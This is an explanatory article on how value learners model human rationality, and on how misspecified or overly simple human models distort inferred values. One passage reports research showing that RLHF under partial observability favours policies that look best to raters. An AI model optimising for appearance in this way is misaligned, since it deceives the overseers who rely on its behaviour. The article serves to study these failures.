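# Is it worse for a value learner to assume too simple a human than too complex a one?

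## What does a value learner assume about people, and what counts as too simple?

A value learner is a computer system that infers what people want from what they do, or from which options they say they prefer. Researchers build such systems because it is hard to write goals down directly. Even for a simple task like clearing a table, a hand-written objective often leaves something out, and a machine that pursues it can produce a result nobody wanted. Learning the objective from people avoids this difficulty, but the system can infer values from behaviour only if it has a model of how values produce behaviour. Every model in use is far cruder than a real person. A model can be wrong by making people too simple or too complicated, and the two mistakes may not be equally harmful.

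### From reward to behaviour and back

The terms "reward function" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step according to how much a person values it. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation. A commuter who cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones is following a policy.

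Actions can have later consequences, so the theory sums reward over time, usually with discounting. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten units of reward three steps from now count as about 7.3. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total.

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function given behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives his definition, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell identified the main difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): many reward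 functions make the same behaviour optimal. The commuter on the bicycle may want the exercise, want to save the fare, or just dislike buses. Ramachandran and Amir concluded that a learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one.

This ambiguity hardly matters for some purposes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an engineer who wants a machine to imitate a skilled driver from a researcher who wants to know what a person wants. The engineer can accept a wrong reward function if the machine drives well, but value learning has the researcher's aim, so the ambiguity matters there.

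### The Boltzmann-rational person

The oldest human model in IRL is a person who always acts optimally. It is brittle. If the commuter prefers cycling, a single bus ride has probability zero under the model, so one lapse rules out the truth. Most of the field therefore moved to a person who is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better options are more likely but never certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the model in a general form. A person facing a choice set C picks option c with probability

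P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Here r(c) is the reward of option c and β is the rationality coefficient. Suppose walking is worth 0 to the commuter, the bus 1 and the bicycle 2. With β = 1 she walks 9% of the time, takes the bus 24% and cycles 67%. With β = 3 she cycles 95% of the time. At β = 0 she chooses each option a third of the time, and as β grows without limit her choices approach those of the optimal person.

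Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for this particular curve. If we assume only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the distribution that adds the least further information (the maximum-entropy one) is the Boltzmann formula. A wider margin gives a lower β. The formula covers many kinds of evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over "do nothing", and the robot can learn from that choice. They note that nobody observes the choice set in such cases, so the learner may get it wrong.

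When an action has later consequences, the formula usually replaces the action's immediate reward with its Q-value, the expected total reward from taking the action now and behaving optimally afterwards. A third standard model, causal entropy maximisation, describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions varied. One justification for this model, given in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that people with limited abilities probably avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. According to the same paper, most IRL algorithms assume one of these three models.

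Many value learners never watch anyone act. They show a person two options and ask which is better. With only A and B in the choice set, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β · r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call it the binary logit. For a given β, the probability of each choice depends only on the gap in reward between the two options. At β = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is one unit and 95% of the time when it is three.

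Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the formula on a large scale. They asked people to choose between pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They treated a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards of its steps, and trained a neural network to match its predicted choices to the real ones. They compare the result to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who will win. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), much of the reward learning behind current language models follows the same template. A person compares two responses, and a reward model learns to predict the person's choice.

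### One bus ride, two conclusions

A small example shows how much a learner's conclusions depend on its human model. Suppose the learner knows that the commuter values either cycling one unit more than the bus or the bus one unit more than cycling. Before watching her, it assigns a probability of 70% to the first possibility and 30% to the second. These probabilities are its *prior*.

She takes the bus. The *likelihood* is the probability of that choice under each possibility, which the learner can get only from its human model. With β = 1, Bradley–Terry gives 27% if she prefers cycling and 73% if she prefers the bus. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.19 and 0.22, and rescaling these to sum to one gives the *posterior*, a 54% chance that she prefers the bus. With β = 3, the likelihoods become 5% and 95%, and the posterior for the bus rises to 90%.

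The commuter is the same in both calculations. If the model also allowed for present bias (giving extra weight to the present over everything later), the ride would be even weaker evidence, because the cold is immediate and the fitness comes later.

### Wrong models and nested models

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the human model and the way people really choose. Skalse and Abate define it using two functions from a person's reward function to her behaviour: g, the true one, and f, the one the learner assumes. If her true reward function is R\*, the learner observes g(R\*) and infers a reward function R_H such that f(R_H) = g(R\*). The model is misspecified whenever f and g differ. This definition already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more of the same data would not correct the mismatch. The mismatch may lie in the formula itself or only in a parameter, such as β or the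 discount rate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the second case separately.

They doubt that anyone will ever build a human model with no misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains. A modeller can still add detail, and the richer model often contains the old one. A *nested model* is a simple model that a richer one contains as a special case, reached by fixing some parameters. For example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + k·d. When k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half. Setting k = 0 gives the simpler model of a person who does not discount. The richer model can always fit the observed choices at least as well as the simple one, because it can reproduce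 the simple model exactly.

Some psychologically refined models of people do not contain the rational person as a special case. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled biased people by changing one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation recursively, as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Their optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes by an amount ω, and is rational when ω = 0. But they also model a person who judges a stretch of experience by its best moment instead of its total, and no setting of that model's parameter turns the maximum back into a sum.

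### Three senses of "simpler"

People who worry about simple human models mean different things by "simple." In statistics, a simpler model has fewer *free parameters*, which are the numbers estimated from data. A model that assumes people act optimally has no free parameters beyond the reward function. Evans and colleagues' model adds several: how strongly a person discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, what she believes about the world, and whether she foresees her own temptations.

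A model can also be simple because it assumes people have more *ability*, meaning more rationality, knowledge or attention, than they really do. Boltzmann noise does not fully correct this, because the Boltzmann-rational commuter sometimes picks the wrong action but still evaluates every possible future correctly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that standard IRL assumes people sum reward over all future steps. They instead modeled people as looking only a few steps ahead, with the number of steps varying by situation. On data from 52 people crossing a simulated road, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65%. The inferred reward function was still consistent with the standard method's, so a model can predict people's actions better without changing the conclusion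 about what they value.

A value learner can also assume too simple a picture of what people know and what they attend to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work, even on human error, treats a person's policy as fixed over time, which is odd for anyone still learning the task. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that if people attend equally to every comparison, limited attention only rescales the reward, but if attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no reward function that fits. Under Bradley–Terry with a single β, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because each is β times a difference in reward and the differences cancel around the loop. If β varies with attention from pair to pair, the terms generally don't cancel.

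The last sense is about *strategy*. A person who knows that a machine is watching may act to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a "literal" person, who only pursues her goal, is as likely to take the pavement as the lawn. A "pedagogic" person always crosses the lawn, to show the robot that it is allowed. A walk on the pavement is therefore much stronger evidence that the grass is forbidden if the robot expects a pedagogic person than if it expects a literal one. In the paper's model, a weight κ sets how much the person cares about teaching, and at κ = 0 she is literal.

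These senses come apart as soon as one lines up actual additions to the model.

| Addition to the human model | Setting that removes it | The person becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in choosing (Jeon and colleagues) | β → ∞ | less able |
| Looking only h steps ahead (Chan and colleagues) | h → ∞ | less able |
| Optimism about luck (Chan and colleagues) | ω = 0 | less able |
| Hyperbolic discounting (Evans and colleagues) | k = 0 | less consistent |
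| Teaching the learner (Milli and Dragan) | κ = 0 | more sophisticated |

Every row adds a parameter. The first four limit the person, and the last gives her a skill. Someone who calls a model too simple may therefore mean that the person in it is too clever or that she is not clever enough, and following advice to use a richer model could make her less capable or more so. The number of parameters doesn't show how capable she is either, since a model of a person who chooses at random (β = 0) has as few parameters as a model of one who never errs.

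### Left free or fixed at a guess

A modeller who adds a bias can infer its strength from the data or fix it in advance, and either way the result is called "a more realistic model". Evans and colleagues start with a uniform prior over a range of values for each feature of the person, then infer her preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together from her actions. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human raters keep making some errors even when one clip is clearly better. Under that assumption, the predicted chance of picking the better clip can never exceed 95%.

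Fixing a model's extra parameter leaves it with as many free parameters as the simple model, but it can no longer reduce to the simple model. If the learner fixes the discount parameter k at 1 and the person does not discount at all, it can explain her patience only by adjusting its estimate of how much she values what comes later.

Assuming the wrong *kind* of bias can lead to stranger errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that instead attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a system trying to help could then delete the draft so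 that the student can do it again.

Leaving a parameter free helps only if the data can determine its value, in which case the parameter is *identified*. The rationality coefficient β is hard to identify because it appears in the Boltzmann formula only as a product with r, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that a demonstrator whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes is indistinguishable from one with a rescaled reward function. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that much earlier work left β at 1 or set it by rule of thumb. Their alternative is a calibration round in which people pursue a reward function given by the experimenter, so r is known and β can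 be estimated from their choices.

### What would count as worse

If a value learner's model of a person is bound to be wrong, does the person lose more when the model leaves out something real about her or when it includes something that isn't there? The usual measure of this loss is *regret*, the true reward lost when a machine acts on the inferred values instead of the real ones. The question has to be asked separately for parameters, ability and strategy, and also for extra parameters left free and extra parameters fixed at a guess.

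Chan and colleagues describe a circularity in testing reward inference on real people. To score an inferred reward function, an experimenter needs the true one. But the experimenter can learn a person's true reward function only by interpreting what that person does or reports, which requires a human model that may be wrong in the very respect being tested. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating people whose reward functions they had chosen.

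## How does a bias left out of the model turn into a false value?

A value learner's designers usually choose the human model, and often the list of options and the workings of the environment too. The learner can adjust only the reward function and sometimes the rationality coefficient β, which it changes until its predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. Suppose a person has a habit that the model leaves out, such as reaching for whatever is nearest when she is tired. The habit still affects the data, so the reward function that fits best may be one in which she likes whatever is near.

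Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives an example in which customers want cold drinks on warm days, but the sales records don't include the temperature. If something else in the records rises and falls with the temperature, the fitted model may treat that as the reason people want cold drinks. The estimated values of the drinks may also move closer together, so that random noise can explain why customers switch between them. Steinhardt expects a mix of such effects in practice, along with systematic errors about what customers want.

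Lowering β adds noise to the model, which moves every predicted choice towards 50/50. A low β can therefore explain someone who picks the better of two options only 60% of the time, but not someone who picks the worse one 73% of the time. To fit that person's choices, the learner has to rank the worse option above the better one.

### A snack today or a salad tomorrow

Suppose a snack is worth 6 to someone when she eats it, and a salad is worth 10, but its benefit comes a day later. Her present bias halves the weight she gives any delayed benefit, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

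When she chooses on the spot, the snack counts as 6 and the salad as 5. The snack is ahead by 1, and she takes it 73% of the time. When she orders a day ahead, both rewards are in the future, so the snack counts as 3 and the salad as 5. The salad is then ahead by 2, and she picks it 88% of the time. Her values are the same on both occasions, and without the bias the salad is worth 4 more than the snack.

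A learner with no present bias in its model gets the gap in value by running the formula backwards. If she picks the salad with frequency *p*, the salad's lead is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). From on-the-spot choices alone, the learner infers that the snack is better by 1. From an equal mix of the two kinds, in which she picks the salad 57.5% of the time, it infers that the salad is better by 0.3. Other mixtures give other answers:

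| Share of choices made on the spot | How often she picks the salad | Inferred lead of the salad (true lead: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.3 |
| 75% | 42% | −0.3 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.0 |

Even the choices made a day ahead give 2 instead of 4. The bias halves both values and therefore the gap between them, and a learner with β fixed at 1 interprets the smaller gap as a weaker preference. Once more than about 62% of the choices are made on the spot, the inferred ranking is reversed. Steinhardt makes the same point with a straight line fitted to a curve, where the best slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model has too little data and fits the noise, because here the error can persist even with unlimited data.

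More data would only narrow the learner's estimate around the wrong value. After 100 choices from the equal mix, the estimate of 0.3 has a standard deviation of about 0.2. After 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the true value of 4 is more than 180 standard deviations away. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a general result that when no version of the model is true, a Bayesian learner's beliefs gather around the version closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over the choices people really make, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to the probability the model gives it. In the snack example, the closest version is the one that predicts the right overall share of salads.

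Statisticians call the number such a learner ends up with the *pseudo-true* value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls it "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification" and warns that it can be dangerous when the researcher wanted some other quantity. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) says it may not be meaningful, especially when the data contain outliers, which strongly affect this measure of closeness.

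How much the person loses depends on what a machine does with the estimate. A machine that learned only from on-the-spot choices would serve her the snack, and she would lose 4 units each time. One that learned from the equal mix would correctly serve the salad, but the preference it has learned is so weak that it would switch to the snack if the salad took an extra half unit of effort to get. She would then lose 3.5 units.

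### Real snacks and groceries

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran an experiment much like this example. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to be delivered a week later. When they came back, they asked what each person wanted right now. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 switched to chocolate, crisps or nuts. Of the 101 who had ordered one of the unhealthy snacks, only about five switched to fruit. Fruit fell from half of the choices to about a sixth. A learner with β = 1 that treated the group as one person would infer from the first set of choices that fruit and the unhealthy snacks were equally good, and from the second set that the unhealthy snacks were better by about 1.6.

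Hunger affected the choices as well. Among people who knew their snack would arrive just after lunch, 44% of those who ordered while hungry chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who ordered on a full stomach. A learner with no record of when people had last eaten could explain this only as a difference in taste.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, studied 389 grocery shoppers in Chicago and Los Angeles. Each shopper filled a ten-dollar basket from a list of 20 foods, for delivery a week later. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items. When shoppers had no chance to commit to their orders beforehand, 46% made at least one exchange, and the baskets ended up with fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. The economists then used a relative of the logit model to estimate how much the shoppers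 valued each attribute of a food. They fitted it separately to the advance orders and the choices made at the door, and fruits and vegetables had a significantly lower value at the door. A learner with present bias in its model could try to explain the choices at both times with one set of values.

The study also raises doubt about which values count as true. The snack example takes 4 as the true gap because it counts the person's values without the bias. Economists usually do the same, but Sadoff and colleagues describe this as "simply tradition". They estimated that the median shopper who made an exchange lost around 5% by the values estimated from the advance orders, but gained about as much by the values estimated at the door. When they estimated values from only the foods that shoppers had treated the same way both times, they found that half of the inconsistent shoppers lost out.

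Someone who sides with her choices at the counter could say that the snack really is better by 1, and that the learner trained on those choices made no mistake. But the 0.3 that a learner gets from mixed data is wrong on either view, because it depends on how often the learner happened to watch her at the counter.

Online platforms face a similar problem when they learn from clicks. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models users as having two utility functions, one for their true preferences and another that also includes how tempting each item is. The second determines what they choose, so engagement may be a poor guide to what they value.

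### Simulated people with known rewards

Chan and colleagues measured the damage using simulated people whose reward functions they knew. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried a reward of one of four sizes, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with a single bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner then updated its beliefs by computing Bayes' rule exactly, so no error came from approximation.

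The biases affected different parts of planning. For example, a person with an illusion of control raises the probability of each outcome to a power *n* and rescales the results, so at high *n* she plans as if the most likely outcome were certain. A loss-averse person shrinks large gains and losses and gives losses extra weight.

Chan and colleagues scored the learner by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it ends up giving to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and spread its belief evenly over all 64 possible reward functions would score ln 64, or about 4.2. If it studied the behaviour and lowered the probability of the true reward function to one in a thousand, it would score about 6.9.

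They tested a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 when the person really has one of the other biases. Inference became so poor that the learner could have done better by keeping its prior and ignoring the behaviour. Using the wrong model worsened inference far more than switching from one correctly modelled bias to another. This happens because the learner attributes the effects of the bias to the person's reward function. Each step of behaviour moves probability onto particular wrong reward functions, and a longer record can move more of it.

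One of their examples takes place on a five-by-five grid of ice and holes, with one reward near the top and another near the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom reward because the top one is beyond her horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes she considered both, so it concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one, even though her walk contains no information about the top one.

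The learner does not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann learner, which treats the bias as noise. Chan and colleagues also tested two kinds of short-sightedness, one in which a person looks a fixed number of steps ahead and one in which she discounts the future too steeply. A learner that assumed one kind when the person had the other also beat the Boltzmann learner. These tests don't show how a learner would find out which type of bias a person has.

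### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues expected biased people to be harder to learn from, even when the learner had the right model. But every type of bias they tried, except loss aversion, had at least one setting at which the learner inferred rewards better than it did from a perfectly rational person. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

Suppose now that the person in the snack example never chooses at random, and that the learner knows the snack is worth 6 but not what the salad is worth. If she is rational, she always takes the salad, which shows only that it is worth more than 6. If she halves later rewards, and the learner knows this, she takes the snack on the spot but orders the salad when choosing ahead. The first choice shows that half the salad's value is less than 6, and the second shows that its full value is more than 6, so the learner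 can place the salad's value between 6 and 12.

Random slips can help the learner for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between an action worth nothing and one worth an unknown positive whole number θ. A rational person takes the second whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person slips less often the larger θ is, so a learner that knows β and can watch her long enough can work out θ exactly from how often she slips.

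They also found the effect in a driving simulation, where the learner had to infer how much a driver cared about keeping up her speed. There were four possibilities, so a learner that knew nothing would have a log loss of 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her preference, so the learner's loss was still 1.383. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690.

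The learner in this test knew the driver's planning horizon exactly, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the gain depends on precise models of people's biases. Most of their evidence also comes from very small artificial worlds. Log loss measures how much probability the learner gives the true reward function, which is different from regret. A learner can favour a wrong reward function and still choose well if it leads to the same actions as the true one.

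### Doughnuts and deadlines

The same thing happens when the model leaves out temptation. Evans and colleagues imagined a neighbourhood with two identical doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a little later, so a doughnut can be tempting up close even for someone who would rather eat at the café. People who discount hyperbolically fall into two types. A *Naive* person doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A *Sophisticated* person expects to give in if she walks past the shop, so she takes a longer route.

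Someone who plans optimally would take neither walk. If the Naive person had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the other shop, which was closer to where she started. A learner that assumes only optimal planning and noise has to treat such a walk as a series of random mistakes.

Evans and colleagues then gave their learner three walks by the same person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and on the third she took the long way round to the café. When the model included temptation, the learner assigned a 59% probability to her really preferring the café. Without temptation in the model, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the third walk as noise.

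To check which answer was more sensible, the researchers showed the same walks to 50 people. Of these, 54% said the walker preferred the café, with a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. It still counts against the rule that people most want whatever they choose most often, because few respondents would have said the café if they had followed that rule. In another test, the researchers told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before, then asked them to rate explanations for the single walks. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. All of these tests measure agreement with human intuition, since the imaginary walker has no true preference to compare with.

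In an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work lowers her reward by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much she values having it done. She waits until the last day, whereas someone who plans optimally would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only lowers the reward.

They ran two learners on her choices. One assumed optimal planning with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of data in which she relaxed, it inferred with very high confidence that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort required. When she finished it on the ninth day, the learner inferred that her behaviour was very noisy, and its estimate of her values returned to roughly where it had started. It had misinterpreted the bias first as indifference and then as randomness. The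 other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never inferred with confidence that she didn't care.

The timing matters if a machine has to act before the deadline. On day six, an assistant using the first learner would have good reason, by its own estimate, to help her drop the paper.

### Closed cafés and unlocked doors

People also act on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed would have to find another motive, such as a fondness for walks. They also mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords, and a learner might conclude that this person wants to reset them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose mistakes come from imperfect memory and presents a method for inferring the flaws in their memory from what they do. It still assumes that both the person and the learner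 know how the environment works.

Allowing for false beliefs gives the learner more explanations to choose from. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, the long route to the vegetarian café also led towards a noodle shop that was closed. The person may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut. Their learner treated both as possible. If she strongly believed that the shop was open, the walk was evidence that she liked noodles; otherwise, it wasn't evidence either way. When the experimenters asked people to explain the walks without telling them what the walker knew, people suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences each more often than temptation.

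Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, which psychologists call a *construal*. Keeping track of every detail takes effort, so people plan with only the few that seem useful. In the paper's main example, a woman wants coffee from a bakery in a courtyard. The only way in is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise this, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant that she likes less. An observer who assumes she knows she can get in through the building will wrongly conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

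They turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. A person could walk through the squares in the blocks that were a slightly lighter blue. One simulated walker preferred the pink goal but believed every block was solid. In one of three mazes she could reach the pink goal anyway, and she did. In the other two she went to the yellow goal instead.

A learner that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow. A learner that inferred both her rewards and her construal, the maze as she pictured it, got the right answer from the same three walks. When the walker knew about the passages, the two learners did about equally well. Rane and colleagues also derive a bound on how much can be lost by ignoring construals, and the bound grows with the mismatch between the real maze and the walker's construal.

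The researchers then showed the walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.97) than with the reward-only learner's (0.76), although each correlation is based on only four points. The researchers had told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the passages. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information when they have it, but is weaker evidence about whether they would think of it themselves. The researchers had given the joint learner similar help by telling it which detail a walker might miss.

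Adjusting the reward function can't always fully make up for a bias left out of the model. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. The driver earned 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty, but a car on ice slid sideways 40% of the time. The researchers generated 100 drives and fitted a model to them that assumed full attention. This model could explain why the driver kept crossing ice by adding a bonus for driving on it, and could also adjust the discount rate and two kinds of noise.

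The best fit was still poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first patch and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver was also much more erratic and sometimes missed the goal. Some of the inattention had turned into a liking for ice and some into noise, and the rest remained as prediction errors that a researcher could have spotted. But Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of bonus. A reward function with a separate number for every square and action could fit the drives more closely and leave fewer errors to spot.

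False beliefs also affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers raters who see only part of it and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. If what happened fully determines what they see, RLHF learns the value that raters believe each episode had. Even with unlimited comparisons, the policy that scores highest on this learned value is the one whose behaviour looks best to the raters, which may not be the best policy.

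### Good predictions from wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans explain why a learner with wrong values often still predicts behavior well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that models her goal could be right every time, but a small error in its model of how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%. Researchers who pick the more accurate learner would then pick the one with the wrong values.

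Steinhardt and Evans raise a reasonable objection to their own argument. A person who studies for an exam behaves differently in many small ways from one who reads for fun, so a learner that correctly inferred her goal should predict these details better. They answer with a precedent from computational linguistics. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree-like structure, so researchers expected language models built on trees to predict text better than models that treated it as a chain of words. The chain models predicted better, because the tree structure mattered only in uncommon cases.

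Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by whether it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including some that have not occurred. This test exposes the error in the boring task example, because the learner that inferred the wrong values predicts that the person would turn down a short cut to her goal and carry on with the task. Steinhardt admits that it is less clear how to train a system this way, since nobody has data from situations that never occurred.

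A reader of his essay objected that only weak learners have this problem. A system able to do scientific research, the reader argued, would treat its human model as one hypothesis among many and, if it fitted badly, try others until one matched the data. The reader may well be right about cases where a wrong model predicts badly somewhere. A capable learner that sorted the snack choices by timing would soon see that one fixed gap in value can't produce salad rates of both 27% and 88%.

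The objection is weaker when the wrong account predicts well everywhere. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective cure were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or is sure that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined situations. Yet few people would want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with endless data from random hypothetical situations.

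Steinhardt and Evans think that some choices may be better evidence than others. A person who takes time over a decision, consults experts or tries out the options first may choose more in line with her values. A learner could give such choices more weight, but its designers would first have to decide what counts as enough reflection. Steinhardt and Evans say that how to turn the idea into a safe and workable algorithm is an open problem.

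## Is it safer to credit people with too much ability or too little?

Designers who don't know which biases their human model has missed could still leave a margin for error by treating people as a little less capable than they seem. Researchers have tried this with two parts of the model, the rationality coefficient β and the choice set (the options a person considered and could have chosen). A learner overestimates a person's ability if it sets β too high or includes options she never had.

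### The price of one mistake

Suppose two options differ in value by 1 and a person picks the worse one. The Boltzmann formula gives this mistake a probability of 0.27 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 10. If a learner started with equal belief in the two possible rankings, this one mistake would lower its belief in the true ranking to 27% at β = 1 and to about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10.

Ghosal and colleagues state three propositions about this effect. If a person's choice is worth Δ less to her than the best option, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under her true reward function. This bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also makes the learner more confident. At β = 0 it ignores her choices and keeps its prior, and as β grows without limit it discards every reward function under which another option would have been better.

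The remaining proposition is that when a person never makes mistakes, no reward function fits her choices better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee by 0.1 and always picks tea. At β = 1, her true reward function gives each choice of tea a probability of 52%, while one that puts tea ahead by 1 gives it 73% and so fits better. But a weaker claim is true and is enough for the argument. When someone picks the best of *n* options, her true reward function gives that choice a probability of at least 1/*n* at any β. One such choice can therefore count against the true reward function by a factor of at most *n*, whereas one bad choice can count against it by a factor of thousands.

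Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect on ten-by-ten grids of coloured tiles. A reward function gave each of four colours a value, and the learner considered 1,000 such functions. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback by walking through the grid, choosing between two walks, or stopping a robot partway along one. The researchers scored regret on a scale where 0 means the learner does as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 means it does no better than a random policy.

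One learner always assumed β = 1, and another estimated β in a calibration round. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, the first learner had far higher regret. The second did about as well as a learner that knew the true β. When people were more reliable than β = 1, the first learner's mistake had little effect on regret. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. However, regret doesn't capture all of the error. The learner that assumed too low a β estimated the values of the four colours less accurately, even though its estimates led to good behaviour.

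Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a Bayesian learner on demonstrators with four values of β, from nearly random to optimal, and had the learner assume each of the four values for each demonstrator. They measured the probability the learner gave to the best action. With very few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed less rationality than the demonstrator had. Overall, a slight underestimate did better than an overestimate.

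### When more data repair the damage

In the example with two options, the harm from assuming a high β is temporary, because each correct choice cancels one mistake whatever β the learner assumes. If the person's true β is 1, there is an 18% chance that mistakes outnumber correct choices after three choices. In that case, a learner that assumes β = 10 would be more than 99.99% sure of the wrong ranking, while one that assumes β = 1 would usually be only 73% sure of it. After 25 choices, the chance that mistakes outnumber correct choices falls below 1%, so the overconfidence mainly matters if the learner acts after only a few choices.

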